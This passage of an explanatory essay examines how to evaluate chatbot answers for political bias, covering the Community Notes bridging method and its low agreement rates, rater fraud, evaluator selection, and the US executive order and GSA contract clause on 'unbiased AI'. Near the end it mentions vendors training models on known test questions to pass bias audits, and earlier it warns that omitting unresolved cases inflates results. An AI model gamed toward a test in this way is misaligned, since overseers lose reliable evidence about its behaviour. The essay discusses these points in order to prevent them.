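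Suppose the baseline is 0.3, no rater is especially lenient, and raters on the two sides have leanings of +1 and −1. A note with a general helpfulness of 0.4 and no leaning gets 0.7 from everyone. A partisan note with a general helpfulness of 0.2 and a leaning of 0.4 gets 0.9 from its own side and 0.1 from the other. If 90% of the raters are on its side, the partisan note has the higher simple average, at 0.82. But X ranks notes by general helpfulness, so it ranks the first note higher.

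A company could apply the same method to chatbot answers by asking raters whether each answer is fair, and a politically lopsided pool of raters would then skew the results less. The inferred scale also seems to reflect real political divisions. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell at one end of it, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members fell at the other. In all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, the scale matched the main political divide among X's users.

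The drawback is that agreement is rare. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X showed 11.97%, judged 2.81% unhelpful, and reached no verdict on the other 85.22%. Agreement was even rarer on politics, as seen in the share of notes that X showed around four elections.

| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
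| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X showed 39% of the notes about scams and impersonation. An evaluation that used this method might give clear scores to answers on minor topics and none to the answers people argue about most. It should therefore treat "no agreement" as a separate result and report how often it occurred, because leaving those answers out would make the model look better than it is.

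Volunteers on X also choose which notes to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran the system's code with different groups of raters and found that a few dozen very active users often determined whether a note appeared. A company can prevent this by assigning answers to raters at random and limiting how many each person scores.

### Objections to balancing two sides

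Rules that reward agreement can also reward falsehood. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update, and one of the posts got 4.6 million views. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim, and plenty of volunteers rated them, but none won approval from both sides. A test of equal approval might likewise fail a chatbot that plainly corrected the claim and pass one that called the count "disputed".

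Stray and colleagues expect the rule to encourage accuracy, because raters will object to misleading arguments from the other side. The Los Angeles case suggests that this does not always work, although those raters were volunteers during an election dispute. Stray and colleagues limited their survey to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and accept that the rule's effect on factual accuracy still needs testing. A cautious company would check an answer's factual claims against evidence before asking for both sides' approval.

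Panels of Democrats and Republicans also leave out other views. A libertarian and a religious conservative may both vote Republican but disagree about drugs. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. This is a good reason to sort raters by their position on each issue, as the researchers did, and to use party only for a summary.

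Some issues have more than two sides. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides in opinion data, using a method that guarantees fair representation to any like-minded group above a certain size. If an answer covers four sides, that size is a quarter of the population. A group of 10% would have no such guarantee, so somebody still has to decide how many sides to cover. Covering more sides also makes an answer harder to read.

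Raters may misstate their politics too. A company that needs more Republicans may pay extra for them, which gives Democrats a reason to pose as Republicans. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would call an answer fair, but a fifth of the raters listed as Republicans are really Democrats. The measured Republican figure rises to 44%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Activists could distort the results more by joining the other side's group and rating strategically.

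Official party registration, which researchers used to identify the party of credit analysts and doctors, is harder to fake than self-reported leanings but isn't public everywhere. Panel designers can also infer raters' leanings from their scores, as Community Notes does, and look for people whose scores don't match the leanings they reported. Some of them will be honest people with unusual opinions, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal.

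### Who chooses the evaluators

A company that picks its own evaluators can make a panel look balanced when it isn't, for example by choosing three firm liberals and three conservatives who rarely disagree with them. Courts partly solve this problem because politicians choose the judges, but a more or less random process assigns them to cases. Similarly, organisations on each side could nominate raters, and a lottery could assign them to answers. But campaign groups would probably nominate loyal partisans, who may be more divided than ordinary raters. Choosing raters from the public by lottery would avoid that, but they would need training.

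Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* proposes relying on experts. The company has recruited specialists from both parties in intelligence, journalism, research and foreign policy, and its AI graders learn from their judgements. Andrew Hall, who wrote the essay, helped run the survey of perceived slant and advises the company. He argues that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government, because AI companies lack expertise in political disputes and have biases of their own, and officials have a political interest in the result.

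The argument is reasonable, but Forum AI has a commercial interest in it because the company is building the kind of independent evaluation that Hall recommends. The essay does not report how often its Republican and Democratic experts agree. Expertise does not guarantee neutrality, since specialist judges were more divided by ideology than their colleagues. An AI grader that learns from the experts' combined judgements could hide their disagreements. To measure them, the company could train one grader on the Republicans' judgements and another on the Democrats', then publish how often the two differ.

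Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recommends recruiting raters with more varied politics and creating a shared test that outsiders can run. When the researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, one quiz showed that Grok had moved clearly to the right, but another placed it on the left. Well-meaning evaluators could reach either conclusion, depending on which quiz they or their employer chose.

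### The US government's rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

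Brookings points out that the order's account of ideological bias includes concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which are associated with the left. An evaluator who looks mainly for these concepts will find more left-wing than right-wing bias, even in a model that leans left and right equally often.

The budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in Vought's December 2025 memo. Agencies must request a vendor's usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. For sensitive uses, they can ask for more, such as results from tests with paired political prompts. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

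The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it, which nobody could safely promise about a system whose answers vary from one run to the next. The June draft also let the government test models without warning, using benchmarks it could keep secret until it penalised a contractor. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to that draft.

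The final version of GSA's AI contract clause is much weaker. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and nearly every mention of "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The executive order and the budget office's memo still apply, so agencies remain bound by the neutrality principle even though the clause hardly mentions it.

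None of the parties that check compliance is independent, and the budget office's memo does not require an outside audit. Vendors supply the documents and must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. Agencies review the documents and collect complaints from staff. The government may also run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

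### Arguments over the government's role

The government has a good claim to test what it buys. A biased model could affect how officials answer the public or summarise evidence, and as a large customer, the government can get information that companies would not give a researcher. Even a critic of the clause, Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that it is hard to criticise evaluating models for bias.

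McSherry objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean very different things to different people. Officials could decide that an opinion is ideological and refuse to work with companies whose models express it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did. But he warns that an administration could still read the clause's call for accuracy and objectivity broadly to pressure a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, told Will that the changes show how unworkable the neutrality requirement is, technically and contractually.

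Hall instead argues that the government should set ground rules but not rule on particular answers, because ruling on answers would lead to the kind of state control of information that the First Amendment exists to prevent. His essay for Forum AI describes how accusations of bias can enter an unrelated dispute. When the Trump administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in early 2026, after a disagreement over autonomous weapons and surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that the military's AI "will not be woke".

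The court evidence gives some support to these worries. Trump's appeals court appointees voted overwhelmingly for his policies in 2025, though perhaps partly because of which cases they heard, even though those judges have jobs for life and publish their reasons. Officials who test chatbots for an agency report to the president, and some of the responses they score will be about the president's policies. Publishing the rubric and retired test questions would let outsiders check whether officials score criticism of Republican and Democratic presidents the same way. The current questions could stay secret so that vendors can't train their models to pass.
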